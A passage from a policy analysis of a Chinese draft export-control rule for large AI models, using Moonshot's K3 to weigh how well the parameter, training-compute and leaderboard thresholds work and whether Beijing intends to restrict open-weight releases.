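| US rule of 2025: closed weights, more than 10^26 FLOP | Open weights, about 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Chinese draft: at least 10^26 FLOP | About 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Chinese draft: at least 2 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion | Yes |
| Chinese draft: global top ten | First on a major coding leaderboard in July 2026 | Yes, if officials accept that leaderboard |

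The draft requires a licence if a model meets any one of its criteria, so Moonshot would have needed one to publish K3. Now that the weights are published, they would be exempt, but Moonshot's unpublished training code and intermediate checkpoints would not be.

### How well the parameter test works

Anyone can check the parameter count of a published model. The count doesn't depend on numerical precision, so storing K3's experts at 4 bits doesn't change it. But a regulator has to count the parameters directly instead of inferring the number from file size. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, and someone who assumed one byte per parameter would wrongly get 1.56 trillion parameters, which is under the 2 trillion line.

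According to ChinaTalk, Epoch AI's data show four Chinese models above the threshold since mid-2024: K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. ChinaTalk expects the next releases from several other labs to cross it. That seems likely for DeepSeek, whose largest model grew from 671 billion parameters in December 2024 to 1.6 trillion in April 2026.

ChinaTalk points out that the test is easy to avoid because the developer chooses the number of parameters. K3's configuration has 896 routed experts in each of 92 layers, and each expert has about 33 million parameters. Moonshot could have kept K3 just under 2 trillion parameters by using 639 experts per layer instead.

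The smaller K3 would still have about 104 billion active parameters, since each token would pass through 16 routed experts as before. It would cost about the same to train on the same text and produce tokens at about the same speed. It would probably contain less factual knowledge. The line that Li fitted to 93 open models implies a drop of about 2 percentage points on questions about obscure facts. Its other abilities might suffer too, but many developers could accept these losses to avoid needing a licence.

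ChinaTalk argues that parameters are still a better proxy than training compute for Chinese models, because Chinese labs have few chips and rely heavily on mixtures of experts, which use little training compute for their size. This is a good reason to have the parameter test, though total size is an imperfect measure of ability in such models. A developer can add experts with little extra compute and train them badly, and the model would still need a licence.

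### How well the training-compute test works

No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the 10^26 FLOP threshold. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of that. Such estimates are normally uncertain by a factor of two or three, so K3 would probably still be below the threshold even if the estimate were off by that much.

Chips are the main reason for the gap. At the utilisation rates assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take 13,000 to 31,000 GB300s or 220,000 to 520,000 H20s. Chinese companies are not allowed to buy GB300s, and that many H20s would be a large share of what China probably received in 2024. As long as American chip controls keep Chinese training runs small, China's own compute test will cover few Chinese models.

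A fixed compute threshold also covers fewer of the capable models as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold each year, as in the estimates that Patel and colleagues cite, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in January 2025 would have taken about 1.3 × 10^25 by July 2026, which is within the estimated range for K3's training compute. The rate is rough, but K3 may be about as capable as the models BIS had in mind when it set the threshold, with roughly a tenth of the compute.

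Only the developer knows how much compute it used to train a model, and it has some freedom in what to count. For K3, officials could count the reinforcement learning for all nine models behind it or only the last step of training. They could also include or leave out the compute another company used for a model whose outputs went into the training data. A developer near the threshold would have good reason to prefer the lower figure, and an outsider with the weights couldn't prove it wrong.

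### How well the leaderboard test works

Of the three tests, the leaderboard test comes closest to measuring ability directly, but it is also the vaguest. The draft refers to evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, without naming any. The rankings can cover things such as overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency. ChinaTalk notes that ranking organisations often disagree because they use different tests and rating methods, and that a top-ten place on a single narrow list might be enough to meet the test.

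Rules based on usage rankings could cover fairly weak models. DeepSeek V4-Flash has only 284 billion parameters, but a cheap model of that size might be used widely enough to reach a top-ten list. Under rankings by training efficiency, one developer might need a licence because its model took very little compute to train, while a rival needed one because its model took more than 10^26 FLOP.

A model's rank can also change when other companies release models. A model could be in the top ten when its developer starts a licence application and in fifteenth place by the time the application is finished.

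The timing of a release matters even more, because testers can't rank a model until they can use it. Under the draft, a lab could avoid the ranking test by publishing a model's weights at launch, since they would already be public, and therefore exempt, by the time a ranking appeared. Moonshot instead offered access to K3 first and promised to release the weights 11 days later. K3 topped the coding leaderboard in between, so Moonshot would have met the ranking test before it published the weights.

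### What outsiders would lose if the largest models stayed private

If Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of models above 2 trillion parameters, outsiders could still test the models' abilities and record their prices and response speeds, since the controls would not cover use through an API. But they could no longer count active parameters, calculate the size of the KV cache or time the models on known chips.

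Access to a model's weights can make estimates of its size much more accurate. Before K3's weights were released, the estimate of its active parameters was less than half the true number. For a fully closed model, outsiders would have only estimates based on prices, which are even rougher.

Estimates of closed American models would also become less accurate, because researchers calibrate the memory-based methods on open models. As closed models grow, researchers will need larger open models for comparison, and most of the likely candidates are Chinese.

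A halt to open releases would also strengthen the US chip controls, because a Chinese developer's shortage of chips would then limit use of its models worldwide. A private successor to K3 would run only where its developer has chips or reaches a private deal with a foreign host. The draft would make it easy for Chinese companies to use their own clouds abroad by granting them automatic licences. But the American rule of November 2026 on remote access would require a US licence for any large number of advanced chips in those clouds. The Chinese licence would be hardest to get for private deals with foreign hosts, and Colville warns that compliance work could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud providers.

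### Whether Beijing is closing its models

Most of the evidence suggests that Beijing doesn't intend to end open releases now. The ministries exempted public weights and proposed automatic licences for new ones. They also have a strong commercial reason to let publication continue, because open weights have brought Chinese companies users worldwide whom they don't have the chips to serve themselves. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes analysts who say the new list won't impede international exchange. Global Times is state media and would be expected to carry that message, but the message is consistent with the text of the draft.

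Thorbecke is more cautious in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, writing that Beijing isn't cutting off the flow of models but "is making clear that it can". Under automatic licensing, officials approve applications on filing, but they could later start reviewing them without a new law. ChinaTalk suggests that the registration duty is meant to give Beijing better data on exports before it decides what to license, and found no earlier revision of the list that had introduced such a duty alongside a draft.

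Fedasiuk expects China to close its AI frontier eventually. The draft would make that easier, but it doesn't show that officials have decided to do it. The Manus case is a better guide to when they intervene. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. They stopped a foreign company from taking control of a Chinese one, which is different from a Chinese lab releasing its weights publicly.

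The draft may affect releases even if officials never refuse a licence. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final, because public weights are exempt. Once it takes effect, companies would have an incentive to stay just under 2 trillion parameters, or to keep the largest version private and sell access to it. Outsiders would still have Chinese models to measure, but the largest open model might not be the best that China can build.
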